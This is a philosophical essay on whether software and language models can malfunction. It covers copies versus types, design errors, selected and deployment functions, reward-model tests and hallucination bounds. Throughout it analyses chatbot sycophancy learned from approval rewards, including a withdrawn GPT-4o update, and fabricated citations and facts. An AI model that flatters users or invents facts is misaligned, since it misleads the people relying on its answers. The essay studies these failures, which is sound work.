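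The same reasoning implies that a copy of a program cannot misfunction. On 5 December 2007 CCP, the company behind the online game *EVE Online*, released an upgrade that deleted boot.ini, a file that Windows uses to start up. In *About the boot.ini issue*, Thorsteinsson (2007), who directed the game's software group, explained to players that some of their computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues trace the problem to the game's software having a file with the same name. They classify the case as a design error because there were no normal copies of the upgrade to compare with the harmful ones.

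Only the software type could still misfunction. Suppose a version of Microsoft Word restarts whenever a user types some English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. If OpenOffice Writer handles the same steps without restarting, the restart is an avoidable side effect of Word. Both programs are examples of a more general type, the word processor, which Floridi and colleagues call a *supertype*. Even if Word were the only word processor, it could be compared with a possible program that met the same requirements and did not restart. Floridi and colleagues accept this as misfunction only in a loose sense, because the cause is always a mistake in the design or specification.

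The argument is convincing about copies but less so about types. Floridi and colleagues judge the program with the plus sign against *x* + *y*, the function its code computes, and conclude that it works. But by that standard no program could fail at its function, because whatever it computed would be its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the more usual view that a system malfunctions when its behaviour is inconsistent with its specification. On that view the program malfunctions, because its specification called for multiplication.

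Their treatment of cameras also leaves room for a different verdict. They allow that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, one might call the model dysfunctional by comparison with cameras in general. One could likewise compare a program that adds with programs for multiplying in general, and call it dysfunctional. They use supertypes to explain how a software type can misfunction, but give no good reason for refusing to use them for dysfunction.

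A program can go wrong without malfunctioning. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) had already argued that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one type of computing error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the paper's classification, inconsistent requirements are mistakes, programs that do not meet their specifications are failures, violations of a programming language's rules are slips, and hardware faults cause operational malfunctions. On this classification, the program with the plus sign would count as a failure.

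### Does every fault trace back to a designer?

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that the case against software malfunction rests on two false assumptions. The first, *complete control*, is that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The second, *self-containedness*, is that software is a complete unit that behaves the same wherever it runs. They say software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people and activities affect how it is made and run. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

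The point about complexity weakens the original argument less than it may seem to. A misplaced plus sign among millions of lines of code is a design error even if nobody could have found it. Computer scientists have long accepted Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove their absence, but this lack of control mainly affects whether the engineer is to blame.

The attack on self-containedness is more serious, and the *EVE Online* case helps to show why. The same upgrade deleted the same file on many computers, but only some failed to start, because the computers differed, although no hardware had broken. One may also ask why Windows let a game delete a file that Windows needed. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, report that de Haas and Houkes in effect hold the engineers of Windows partly responsible,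 but object that this only moves the burden from one group of engineers to another. They agree with de Haas and Houkes that complete control and self-containedness both fail, even though Primiero was one of the philosophers who made the original argument.

The claim that all faults are design errors becomes true by definition if a "design error" includes every failure to foresee what other people's software will do. This is a problem for a defender who replies that CCP's engineers should have anticipated how Windows would behave. In *Can't software malfunction?*, a short note about the paper, De Haas (2025) says there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

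None of this is an example of a faulty copy, since two identical copies in identical surroundings will do the same thing, apart from any randomness in how they run. The objection does show that a copy's behaviour depends on more than the copy itself, and that some failures may not be design errors.

### What counts as a copy of a language model?

When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can usually point to a faulty line. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) explains that a trained network has no such line, because the cause of bad behaviour is spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To apply the argument about copies to a network, we must first decide what counts as the type and what counts as a token. The type could be the network's architecture or a finished set of weights, and a token could be a running copy or even a single answer.

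The architecture is the plan of the network, including how many layers it has and how they connect. It is too general to be the type on its own, because one architecture could learn to play chess or to write news reports, depending on the training data. The architecture together with a training recipe is a better candidate, and each training run then produces a token of that type. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe can end with different models.

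If the type is the training recipe, a model can be a faulty token. Suppose a developer runs one recipe ten times. Nine of the resulting models fabricate 2% of their citations, and the tenth fabricates 20%. The tenth is less reliable than one may justifiably expect of that recipe, which meets Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction. A difference on a single question would not be enough. Buda and colleagues describe the Rashomon effect, in which models that perform equally well on a test contradict one another on individual cases.

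A bad training run could explain why one model hallucinates far more than related models, but not why chatbots hallucinate in general. For example, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, which come from three different companies, all invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

A finished set of weights is the closest match to a compiled program. It is a fixed file that the company can copy onto thousands of machines. If one copy tends to invent court cases, every copy does. There is no sound copy to compare with a faulty one, so the complaint has to be about the type, meaning this set of weights and how it behaves wherever it runs.

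Running copies can differ a little in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) mentions discrepancies between representations of the same network, for example when engineers use real numbers to verify it but rounded "floating point" numbers to train it. Suppose a provider rounds the weights more coarsely to save memory, and its copy makes more mistakes than the original. Customers who expected the original could fairly call that copy dysfunctional. The provider might answer that the copy is a different type, but then the problem is selling it under the old name. Like the upgrade to *EVE Online*, a language model is also not self-contained. Providers can surround the weights with search tools, filters and standing instructions, so the same weights may behave differently in two products.

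A single false answer is not a faulty token of the model, because an answer is something the model produces, not a copy of it. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a true answer on one occasion and a false one on another. Similarly, a pen factory that turns out one dud in ten thousand may be running exactly as it should. For Floridi and colleagues, dysfunction concerns what a thing is capable of, not what it did on one occasion. The *rate* of false answers is much more informative about the model, but it is a property of the weights, so every copy shares it.

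### Does a trained model have a design?

If the type is at fault, Floridi and colleagues would diagnose bad design. In the program that adds, one can find the bad design by reading the code, because it is a plus sign that somebody typed. One can't find bad design in a language model's weights this way, because nobody typed them.

Buda and colleagues divide a machine learning system into the training sample, the training engine and the learned model. They count faults in the sample or the engine as design errors, because people choose the data and the engine's settings. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a program to tell wolves from dogs. Many of the wolves in the training photos stood in snow, and the program learned to go by the background. On this view, the fault is a design error because someone chose the photos, even though nobody wrote a rule about snow.

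The learned model in a commercial chatbot can have a specification of its own. Buda and colleagues say that learned models have none, because what a model does emerges from running the engine on the sample. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Raymond Turner distinguishes specifications from descriptions by what people correct when the document and the system disagree: they change a description to fit the system, but change the system to fit a specification. OpenAI treated its Model Spec as a specification when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that broke the document's rule against sycophancy.

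The factorial program runs an algorithm that someone wrote to meet its specification, and anyone can check the algorithm against that specification. A chatbot has no such algorithm linking the Model Spec to its behaviour. Instead, a training procedure searches for weights with good scores. Its designers can get every setting as they intended and still not know what the resulting model will do.

The claim that a language model "works as designed" is ambiguous. It may mean that the training procedure ran correctly, but correct training can still produce a model that departs from its specification. Or it may mean that the model does what its weights make it do, which is true of every model, including one that has learned nothing.

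Some wrong outputs may also involve no design error at all. Buda and colleagues argue that errors of prediction are inevitable in trained systems. Suppose the correct output for an input *X* is

Y = F(X) + ε

where *F* is the pattern the system is supposed to learn and *ε* is the effect of everything the input leaves out. Training on a limited set of examples yields only an approximation to *F*, and even a perfect copy of *F* would miss *ε*. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all classification algorithms do equally well when one averages over every possible dataset. That average includes datasets quite unlike anything in the world, so the theorem doesn't tell us how often a model must be wrong about real questions. The point about approximation is better evidence. A system with good data and a sound training procedure will still get some cases wrong, although no particular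 wrong answer has to be one of them.

The argument that no single copy can be faulty while the others work therefore applies to language models almost unchanged, because it depends only on the copies being alike. But the claim that every remaining fault is a design error holds at most where one can trace the behaviour to someone's choice about the data or the training.

### Is there a comparable system without the effect?

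Whatever one says about design, one can still ask whether a trained behaviour was avoidable, and an image generator is a good test case. Buda and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for "A person holding a fork" and got photorealistic images of people with forks. When they asked for "A person holding a knife", they got cartoon characters, including a tomato, with wooden spoons. They repeated their tests between August 2024 and May 2025 with similar results. They attribute the cartoons to measures against violent or racially biased images. When they added "in the kitchen" to the request, they got photorealistic images of people with knives.

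The system failed to draw what the user asked for on a single request, but for the product as a whole, which drew most things well, the cartoons were a side effect of its safeguards. Floridi and colleagues find the same relation in a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide because a seal has failed, where the seal dysfunctions and the heater misfunctions. Their avoidability test concerns side effects, so anyone who applies it to a chatbot must first say what the chatbot is for and whether it is otherwise doing that.

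The function also determines which systems are comparable. A generator with no safeguards would draw the knife, but it would also draw the violent pictures, so it is not comparable. Buda and colleagues make a similar point about a credit-scoring system that treats everyone alike by turning down every applicant, which makes it useless. The kitchen request is better evidence, because the same product drew a harmless knife once it had some context. A generator that could recognise harmless requests without the extra words would be comparable.

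It is less clear whether such a generator has to exist, because Floridi and colleagues are inconsistent. Their definition requires only that a comparable type be possible "in principle", which they need for the case in which Word is the only word processor. But when they excuse the petrol car, they require an alternative that people can get without extraordinary effort.

The two readings give very different results for trained models. Some set of weights without a given bad behaviour presumably exists, so on the "in principle" reading almost any bad side effect would be a misfunction. On the practical reading, an unchanged model could start to misfunction on the day a competitor released a better one. That sounds odd, but Floridi and colleagues expect the same change of verdict for petrol cars. The practical reading is more informative. Nobody can write down the better weights directly, so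 the best evidence that a behaviour is avoidable is a system trained to avoid it.

Such a system will rarely avoid the behaviour entirely. If one model produces a bad effect in 10 per cent of its answers and a comparable model in 2 per cent, most of the first model's rate was avoidable, but the remaining 2 per cent may not have been. A fair judgement would have to take account of degrees, which the definition leaves out.

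Rival companies' models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them may not show what caused a difference in behaviour. Retraining the same model with one change, such as removing a reward signal, is more informative. If the behaviour largely disappears and the model is as useful as before, the behaviour was avoidable. If the model becomes much less useful, the behaviour is more like an unavoidable by-product, at least until someone finds another way to train the model.

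## What is the function of a language model?

Nobody can say whether a false answer is a failure, or whether flattery is a side effect, without first saying what the model is for. A model like the one behind ChatGPT has at least five candidate functions:

1. predicting text, which pretraining rewards
2. giving answers that people approve of, or accurate answers, which post-training rewards in some mixture
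3. behaving as the developer's published specification says it should
4. doing the jobs that companies deploy it for and people use it for
5. doing what the role of an assistant requires

Predicting text and giving approved or accurate answers would be selected functions, so a model has them only if training is a form of selection. Functions that come from the specification or from the jobs people give the model depend on what people intend.

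Philosophers have mostly discussed these candidates while asking whether a model's internal states represent the world. According to *teleosemantics*, what a state represents depends on its function. For example, a certain brain state helped ancestral frogs catch flies by carrying information about flies, so its function in today's frogs is to indicate flies. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Applying such a theory to a language model requires saying what functions the model has.

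### Predicting text

In pretraining, a model scores better by giving a higher probability to the word that comes next. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, say it is natural to conclude that a model with no other training (a base model) is supposed to match the probabilities in its training text. Suppose a fifth of the sentences in that text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A base model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 20% meets this standard exactly, even though the capital is Canberra, and it would do worse if it always said "Canberra".

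Still, knowing about the world can help a model predict text, so training may favour such knowledge. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers trained separate classifiers, called probes, to identify from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activity to change what it indicated about a square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model had apparently learned to track the board because this helped it predict moves.

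Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's *proximate* function from its *ultimate* functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). An ultimate function is a broader task that the model performs by predicting tokens, such as making a legal move in a game. They suggest, more speculatively than in the rest of their argument, that pretraining alone can produce ultimate functions in narrow domains like games.

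Hofweber and colleagues would reply that the model's picture of the board is there only to help with prediction. If a simpler but false picture predicted the training text better, a model that used it would be doing what it was supposed to do. In Othello, good prediction almost always requires an accurate picture, because a model with a false picture of the board will predict illegal moves. But people on the web repeat myths and misremember capitals, so a model that predicts web text well must sometimes predict falsehoods.

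Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would probably predict that language very well. Grindrod takes this to support the view that learning to predict text does not give a model functions that involve the world. The example shows that predicting text need not involve the world, but it doesn't rule out that a model trained on ordinary text, where facts do help with prediction, gains a function of tracking facts.

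We can't tell what a language model's function is just by finding that its internal states mirror the world. Researchers have found that a language model's internal activity for colour words partly mirrors the similarities between the colours themselves. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such correspondences are easy to find and that some are coincidences. He says that one counts as a representation only if the model uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. We therefore still have to say which tasks the model performs, and for a model that only takes in and produces text, the obvious tasks are about text.

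### What post-training adds

Most people who use a chatbot use a model that has also had post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training gives the model functions that involve the world. Developers often tell raters to rank answers by norms such as truthfulness, so the reward depends partly on whether the answers match the facts. They argue that the model therefore acquires the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements. An assistant that says Sydney is the capital of Australia fails to perform this function, even if many people on the web say the same.

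The model doesn't have to be accurate very often to have this function. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than missing a real predator. Their alarm still has the function of indicating predators.

Hofweber and colleagues also think post-training can make truth part of the standard for a model. They ask whether models have beliefs, which, unlike things we merely imagine, are defective if they are false. In their view, a model with only pretraining may have no beliefs, but one whose developers rewarded truthful answers can have them. They add that developers might make truth part of the standard earlier, by choosing the pretraining text.

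Raters can only reward what they think is true. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark "Canberra" down. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world itself. The thermostat above a lamp has a similar problem, because its metal strip responds to its own temperature and not the room's. In most cases what raters believe is true, so most of the training record fits both descriptions of the function.

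The objection does not apply equally to every subject. When training rewards a model for writing programs that pass automated tests, nobody's opinion of the programs affects the reward. Accuracy may therefore be a selected function of the model in programming and mathematics, while in questions of taste or personal advice training could select only for approval of the same model's answers. If the tests are wrong, the model learns to satisfy them anyway, but this is still different from pleasing a rater.

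Goldstein and Levinstein describe the two stages of training less favourably than Coelho Mollo and Millière do. They write that models learn to make good predictions about text "and then to tell people what they want to hear". If post-training selects only for that, accuracy is a by-product that appears when people happen to want it. Both descriptions are too simple, because training rewards several qualities at once. A company's training may favour truth over approval or the reverse, depending on how the company instructs its raters and what other signals it uses.

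Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to make such a difference. Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and GPT-3 wrote impressive text before anyone fine-tuned it, so it would be odd if post-training decided whether a model's states were about the world at all. This objection may be fair when applied to meaning, but it is weaker when applied to function. A locksmith removes only a little metal from a blank key, yet the cuts determine which door the key is for. Similarly, developers post-train a base model because they want to turn it into an assistant.

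An assistant arguably has two functions, giving answers and predicting text, and the second is one of the means by which it does the first. On theories that count only recent selection, an emu's wings have lost the function of flight, and an assistant may likewise have lost the function of prediction if its developers replaced it with something else. But developers usually penalise the assistant during reinforcement learning for moving too far from the model they started with, so selection for plausible text continues.

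Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that this approach becomes less persuasive when applied to language models. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that cannot speak, in which selection favoured feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. If a frog's fly detector fails too often, the frog starves, but nothing comparable happens to a language model. This difference matters for a theory of how states get their meaning, but a thing can have a function that isn't vital to it. A thermostat, for example, can malfunction even though it gains nothing from a warm room.

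### Is training a form of selection?

So far the argument has assumed that training can give a model functions in roughly the way that natural selection gave hearts theirs. Most training works by *gradient descent*. A number called the loss, L, measures how badly the model is doing. A computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and then changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

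w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient (the list of those rates of change), and η for the step size. The computer repeats this procedure many times with different examples.

Goldstein and Levinstein call training "a form of artificial selection", because weights that reduce the loss are more likely to survive. They acknowledge that mutations in nature are random and changes to the weights are not, but argue that in both cases optimisation gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right, because a pigeon breeder who could choose mutations in advance would still be breeding for plumage.

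This reply doesn't address a more serious disanalogy. Natural selection sorts among variants that live at the same time, such as dark and pale moths, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single model. It uses the slope of the loss to work out which nearby settings would do better, without building alternative models to compare. Millikan says that a trait's function must have made a difference in competition with actual alternatives, and a model in pretraining seems to have no competitors. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history is a significant problem for current models, and that philosophers have not examined it enough.

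Tuning an old radio is a similar case. Someone turns the dial until the voices are clear and leaves it there. The dial is at that setting because the setting gives good reception. This satisfies Wright's formula, on which a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. But there is only one dial, so a theory that requires a population of competitors isn't satisfied unless the dial's earlier settings count as competitors.

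Philosophers have also loosened the requirement for reasons unrelated to AI. Justin Garson counts a thing as selected if it lasted longer than others in its population because of what it did, even if it never reproduced. His theory is meant for cases such as the connections between brain cells, where some connections survive and others disappear. The connections in an artificial network are a less certain case, because gradient descent strengthens or weakens them but usually leaves them all in place. The pattern of connection strengths might count as the thing that survives, but it is unclear what population that pattern would belong to.

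Nicholas Shea's theory fits better. He holds that a process can give a system a function if it stabilises a behaviour because of its results, as learning from feedback does. A child who learns to throw a ball into a basket keeps the movements that worked, without any competition among children. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this view when they say that learning may be enough to give a model a function even if training is not selection in the relevant sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also presents Shea's theory as relaxing the evolutionary commitments of older theories.

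The objection about variants is also weaker against reinforcement learning than against pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a model may write eight answers to one prompt, and these are actual alternatives that get different scores from the reward model. The scores are used to change how the model is disposed to answer, much as a pigeon learns to peck the lever that brings food.

Companies also select among whole models when they train several versions, test them and release one. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that, because of choices like these, AI systems undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do. This selection may favour different qualities from those favoured by training. If a company keeps a model because customers return to it, the model's survival may depend on how well it holds their attention, just as a useless bug zapper might stay on the market because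 it makes a satisfying crackle.

Whether a language model has selected functions therefore depends partly on the theory of selection. If selection requires a population of rival variants, pretraining probably gives a model no selected functions, and reinforcement learning is more likely to do so. On Shea's account, both kinds of training can give a model functions. The broader view is more plausible here. Selected functions are useful because they explain why a thing has a disposition by citing what the disposition achieved, and feedback can supply that explanation for a single system, without a population.

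### What the developer's specification says

Several developers publish documents that state how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both call for honesty and discourage sycophancy. If a model's function is to do what its makers intended, these documents are good evidence of that function. By that standard, a model fails to perform its function when it fabricates a reference or gives an insincere compliment.

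A developer's published rules are not conclusive evidence of what it intends, since a company can write down one aim and train for another, as happened when OpenAI rewarded an update to GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. By Turner's test, OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was still a real specification, because OpenAI withdrew the update instead of changing the rule. A rule is closer to publicity if the developer keeps a flattering model and softens the rule's wording.

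A specification also leaves many cases undecided. It may require a model to be both honest and kind without specifying how to respond to a bad poem by a grieving widower. And no specification covers every use that other companies later find for the model.

### Deployment functions

Some philosophers think that the functions that matter don't come from training. Iwan Williams, who also wrote the paper on structural correspondences, gave a talk on this at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). Its abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), is about functions that come from a thing's history, which include its selected functions. Williams proposes replacing these, for AI systems, with what he calls *deployment functions*.

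A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is its deployment function, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. On this account, a fabricated date is a failure whatever the training rewarded. The same would be true if the weights had never been trained. Suppose a computer fault happened to produce a file identical to the weights of a working chatbot. If a company deployed it to answer questions, its wrong answers would be failures, just like any other chatbot's.

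It is harder to explain how intentions could give functions to the parts inside a network, because nobody designed those parts. According to Williams, Hurshman concludes in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the required beliefs about what each component does. This would follow naturally from a theory like Houkes and Vermaas's, which requires a person who ascribes a function to a thing to have justified beliefs about what it can do. An engineer can have such beliefs about a chatbot as a whole, because she can test it, but she can hardly have them about one unit among millions.

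Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, so they could not have intended them. But they did intend the concrete to withstand the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming the plates. Williams concludes that forming the plates is the minerals' function. His general rule is that a component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, so the engineers only need intentions about the whole system.

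The rule resembles Cummins's account of causal-role functions, except that it starts from what the system is supposed to do rather than from a capacity the investigator chooses. Williams says that a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, and that this lets us identify when an internal state misrepresents something. For example, a part of a chatbot whose job is to carry information about dates fails if it carries the wrong date.

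This argument has a gap, at least as worded in the abstract. Under the rule, a component has a function only if it contributes to what the system is for, so a component that never contributes has no function to fail at. Cummins had a similar problem with the thermostat whose contacts had melted. Williams can handle a part that usually retrieves dates correctly but sometimes gets them wrong, because its usual contribution gives it a function. He would need something more, such as a comparison with the parts of similar networks, to say that a part that never worked is defective. The gap does not affect functions of the system as a whole, and most complaints about chatbots concern those functions.

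Williams's main argument against selected functions is that they don't fit what AI researchers want to explain. Researchers who study the insides of models usually want to predict failures, fix bad behaviour and make models more useful. For those purposes it matters how a part contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, and what training once favoured may be irrelevant. That is a good reason to prefer deployment functions for finding and repairing faults, but a weaker one for explaining why a behaviour keeps coming back after repairs, since training may still reward it.

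### When designers, deployers and users want different things

Under the definition of a deployment function, people may design, deploy *or* use the system for the purpose in question. These people often want different things. A developer builds a general assistant, a bank deploys it to answer questions about accounts, and a customer uses it to write a wedding speech. If the speech is dull, the chatbot has failed by this definition, because the customer was using it for that purpose, though the bank might fairly object that it never offered that service.

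The definition has a worse problem when a man uses a chatbot to hear that his business plan is brilliant. Taken literally, it makes praising the plan one of the chatbot's functions, so an honest warning about his cash flow would be a malfunction. Hardly anyone would accept this. A bathroom scale isn't broken when someone uses it to feel good about his weight and it shows a number he doesn't like.

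One solution is that a thing has functions only relative to someone's purposes. The chatbot that praises the plan performs its function relative to what the man wants but fails relative to what the developer wants. Houkes and Vermaas similarly relate functions to use plans. This view avoids contradiction, but it means there is no single answer to whether the chatbot has malfunctioned. It also leaves open which purposes are relevant when someone wants to complain, repair the system or stop using it.

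Another solution is to rank the people involved. The developer sets limits, the company that deploys the model chooses a job within them, and the user chooses tasks within that job. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks their instructions in roughly this order. On this view, the wedding speech is outside the job the bank gave the chatbot, and praising the business plan is not one of the chatbot's functions if the developer has ruled out flattery. The ranking makes sense as a way of running a service, but as an account of function it gives the developer too much authority, because no fault would count as a malfunction if the developer said it was intended.

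A device's stated purpose counts for more than what its owner privately wants from it, at least when others rely on the device. Suppose a taxi owner secretly rigs his meter to overcharge. The meter does what he wants, but his passengers and an inspector would say that it is wrong, because he offered it to them as a device that measures the fare. De Ridder's point that users are entitled to rely on what designers have told them supports this. If a company advertises a chatbot as a source of reliable answers but hopes that compliments will keep people subscribing, the advertised purpose is the better guide to what its customers may call a failure. One may still hesitate to say that the rigged meter is *malfunctioning*, since nothing in it is broken and the owner is cheating.

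The advertised purpose cannot settle every case either. Suppose a company openly sells a companion app whose characters admire everything the user says. A user who knows this and wants it has no reason to call the admiration a malfunction, though his friends may think the product is bad for him. If one of the characters invents a drug dosage, the company will probably say that the app was never meant for medical advice. Whether that is a good defence depends on what users could reasonably expect, which is less clear for a system that will talk about anything.

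### What an assistant ought to do

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the good of a flute player or a sculptor lies in doing that work well, and then looks for a function that belongs to human beings as such. His point about occupations suggests another way to find the function of a chatbot. If a chatbot has the role of an assistant, a good chatbot does an assistant's work well. A human assistant who invents an address instead of admitting that he doesn't know it is bad at his job, even if his employer rewards him for quick answers. But people give chatbots different roles, and some, such as that of a courtier, might include flattery. Besides, being bad at a role is not always a malfunction, since nobody would say that a rude waiter is malfunctioning, even though he is bad at his job.

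### How to tell what training selected for

We can find intended and deployment functions by asking people or reading what they have written. Finding a selected function requires looking at the training, because a behaviour may be common in a trained model even if the training didn't favour it. Three tests help, and they give stronger evidence together than alone.

Researchers can test which feature of an answer a reward model favors by comparing its scores for two answers that differ in only one respect. A similar test works for Sober's toy, where only the small green balls reach the bottom. Dropping in a small red ball would show whether color matters. For a reward model, suppose a user says that his essay is excellent. A researcher writes two replies with the same length, tone and corrections, but only one agrees that the essay is excellent. If the reward model consistently gives that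 reply a higher score, it rewards agreement itself. If the scores are about equal, agreeable answers must have done well for some other reason, such as being longer or more polite. The test needs many pairs because it is difficult to write replies that differ in only one respect.

Another test is to optimise harder and see whether the behaviour becomes stronger. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β determines how heavily the penalty counts. If the optimisation were perfect, the final model would give an answer y to a prompt x with a probability proportional to

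π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer and r is its reward. Suppose that a flattering reply and a frank one are equally likely at the start, and the flattering reply scores 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.5, the flattering reply ends up e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the frank one. If the developers halve β to 0.25, it becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If the two replies had the same score, they would stay equally likely at any value of β.

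This shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. It also means that a behaviour that earns no reward should not become more common relative to equally good alternatives as optimisation increases, unless it accompanies something that does earn a reward. For example, if longer replies score higher and happen to contain more compliments, compliments will increase along with length. Real training does not reach the optimum, so the numbers will not match the formula exactly.

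The remaining test is to change the reward, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. If flattery disappears when compliments stop earning a reward, that is good evidence that training had selected for compliments. If it persists, the cause may be pretraining, since the web contains a lot of flattery, or another reward signal that the developers didn't change. The change has to be narrow. If someone enlarged the holes in Sober's toy, red balls would reach the bottom too, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the old holes had been selecting for colour. Similarly, if developers stopped rewarding warmth, compliments might become rarer even though training had selected only for warmth. A better experiment would keep rewarding warmth and accuracy, and remove only the extra reward for telling users that they were right.

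## Is a hallucination a failure of function?

When a chatbot invents the title of a dissertation, it lacks a fact and states a falsehood instead. Lacking the fact may not be a malfunction, just as a thermostat has not malfunctioned when the boiler runs out of oil. It is harder to say the same of the false statement, unless training selected the model for making such statements. To find out whether it did, we need to know why models hallucinate.

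Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to pretraining, which produces a model that makes some false statements, and to the usual ways of grading models, which then give developers little reason to train it to admit ignorance.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Suppose a program must sort true statements about people's birthdays from an equal number of false ones. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. They prove that a well-calibrated model that sorts these statements badly must also generate falsehoods.

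A language model can do the sorting because it gives every statement a probability. We count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and as false otherwise. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, err_IIV is the share of statements it misclassifies, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

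The model can sort statements wrongly by accepting falsehoods or by rejecting truths. Each falsehood it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible falsehoods, it must generate falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. When it rejects truths, it gives them too little probability, and the missing probability has to go to other statements. If falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the sorting test.

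Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also small and a model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. δ is a cruder measure of calibration that compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the two differed, the model could reduce its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Where sorting is hard, a base model that made no errors would therefore have to be badly calibrated.

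Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as there is in spelling. In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues compare sorting without a pattern to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to label new photographs correctly.

How often a model will get such facts wrong depends on how many of them its training text mentions only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher finds that a fifth of the birds she recorded today belong to species she saw only once. Turing's method estimates that about a fifth of the birds she sees next will belong to species that are not yet on her list. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the model will probably meet many questions about birthdays that the text never mentioned. Kalai and colleagues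 prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, a well-calibrated model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing N is about 0.9, and the bound tells us nothing. The bound is also close to the best possible, since they describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above sr.

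These results assume that the training text contains no errors, so real models may do worse. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework defines truth only by the documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

This affects the verdict on prediction, the simplest candidate for a language model's function. When a base model invents a birthday, the true date would have been a better prediction, although people often say the model is doing just what pretraining selected it to do. Kalai and colleagues note that a base model that perfectly matched error-free text would make no errors, though it would need a prohibitive amount of data. When the right date is unknown, pretraining selects for spreading probability sensibly over the possible dates. False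 birthdays are a by-product of that, as the green balls in Sober's toy were a by-product of selecting small ones. An invented birthday is therefore an imperfect prediction but not a malfunction, because nobody could expect a model to predict an arbitrary date that its training text did not contain.

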